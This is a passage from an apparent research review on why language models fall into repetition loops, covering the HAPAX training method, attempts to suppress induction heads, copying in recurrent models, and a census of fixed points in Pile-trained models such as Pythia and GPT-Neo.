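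The sentiment results are direct evidence about over-copying. The ordinary model scored 64.6% when the examples could include the right label, but almost never gave that label when they did not. It seems to have nearly always chosen from the labels in the examples. HAPAX scored 17.4% in the usual test and 36.8% when the right label was absent, as if it avoided labels that had already appeared. Training pressure to copy therefore contributes to over-copying, but removing it this way can make a model copy too little. In a larger test at 2.8 billion parameters, HAPAX again did better when the examples left out the right answer, scoring 30.3% on the 34 tasks compared with 18.4%.

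In their only test of free generation, Şahin and colleagues had each model continue 20-token openings for up to 128 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then rated the fluency of 100 continuations per model. It rated 84% of the ordinary model's texts as not fluent and gave the middle rating to HAPAX 70% more often than to the ordinary model. In the printed examples, the ordinary model soon began to repeat itself while HAPAX continued the story, but the researchers did not measure whether HAPAX models loop less.

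These examples suggest fewer loops, as does another result. Even at its best, HAPAX predicted the second copy of a Wikipedia passage no better than it would have without seeing the first. A single copy therefore seems to reinforce itself very little in this model. The researchers have released their models, so counting loops in longer outputs would be a straightforward next step.

### Whether induction heads are necessary

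Before settling on HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues tried to prevent induction heads directly. In one attempt, they penalized the prefix-matching attention pattern during training. This weakened the pattern, but the model still learned to copy random tokens by attending to the position next to the expected one. In another attempt, they reset any head whose score passed 0.3, and a model with 160 million parameters ended up with three times as many strong prefix-matching heads as usual. Models seem to learn some way of copying as long as it improves their predictions.

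Models can also copy with fewer of these heads if they have another copying mechanism. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a separate component for copying. They copied random sequences better than ordinary models, although at one sequence length they had only 4 induction heads and the ordinary models had 13 to 15. Copying therefore does not strictly require heads that pass the usual prefix-matching test. Whatever replaces those heads could also cause loops, so a model with fewer induction heads will not necessarily loop less.

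Recurrent models, such as LSTMs, RWKV and Mamba, have a fixed-size state instead of attention heads. Bajaj and colleagues found that Mamba still tends to copy, which could help sustain a loop.

Such models can loop without attention or anything like an induction head. Under greedy decoding, the current state and token completely determine the next ones. A computer stores the state with limited precision, so there are only finitely many combinations of state and token. A model that never stops must eventually return to an earlier combination, and from then on it repeats the text it wrote between the two visits. But the number of combinations is so large that this cycle could be longer than any real output, so the argument does not explain why a model would fall into a short one.

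### Models trained on the same text

If repetition in the training text determined how a model repeats, models of similar size trained on the same text should behave alike. Vera Zúñiga compared 17 pretrained models, including recurrent ones. Each model started with two random tokens and repeatedly chose the most probable next token, dropping the oldest each time so that it always had only two tokens to work from. He counted how many of the 96 runs ended at a token that kept producing itself, which he calls a fixed point.

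The four models in this table are of similar size, and their developers trained all of them on the Pile.

| Model | Type | Runs ending at a fixed point | Most common final token | Runs ending at that token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | Transformer | 43.2% | Newline | 43.2% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | Transformer | 5.2% | "side" | 46.4% |
| RWKV-4 169M | Recurrent | 0% | Newline | 47.4% |
| Mamba 130M | Recurrent | 0% | "The" | 57.3% |

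Pythia and GPT-Neo are both transformers from the same laboratory, but their runs ended at a fixed point at very different rates. The rate was between 36.5% and 80.2% in four Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, and at most 5.2% in three GPT-Neo models with up to 2.7 billion. The difference persists across sizes, and architecture type does not explain it either, because GPT-Neo resembles the recurrent models on this measure.

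In the two larger GPT-Neo models, more than half of the runs ended at a newline, as they often did in Pythia. But a newline led to another newline in Pythia, and usually did not in GPT-Neo. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training text determines which token the runs reach, and that something else about the model determines whether that token repeats.

He also compared Pythia 410M with a version trained on the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. The share of runs ending at a fixed point barely changed, from 45.8% to 42.7%. However, the smaller collection had only about 207 billion tokens and training used about 300 billion, so the second model was trained on much of its text twice. This brought back some of the repetition and makes the comparison less informative.

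The census provides little evidence about the loops that users encounter. When the window contains two different tokens, an induction head has no earlier match to copy from, and most natural loops are longer than the window. A model with a score of zero can still loop, because the score counts only cycles of a single token. There are only finitely many pairs of tokens, so every run must end in a cycle if it continues long enough, and RWKV and Mamba could have ended in longer cycles.

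The result also depends heavily on the narrow window. In a companion paper, Vera Zúñiga found that fixed points disappeared in four of six models with a window of 16 tokens. Putting nine tokens of text before the starting pair was enough to change how he classified a model.

One independent researcher did all this work, and he did not test whether the models with fixed points loop more often when generating ordinary text. The models also differ in their tokenizers, training schedules and data order, so the cause of the difference between Pythia and GPT-Neo cannot be determined from the census. He acknowledges that the census does not contradict the experiments by Li and colleagues. Two models trained on the same text can behave differently even if changing that text would change them both.
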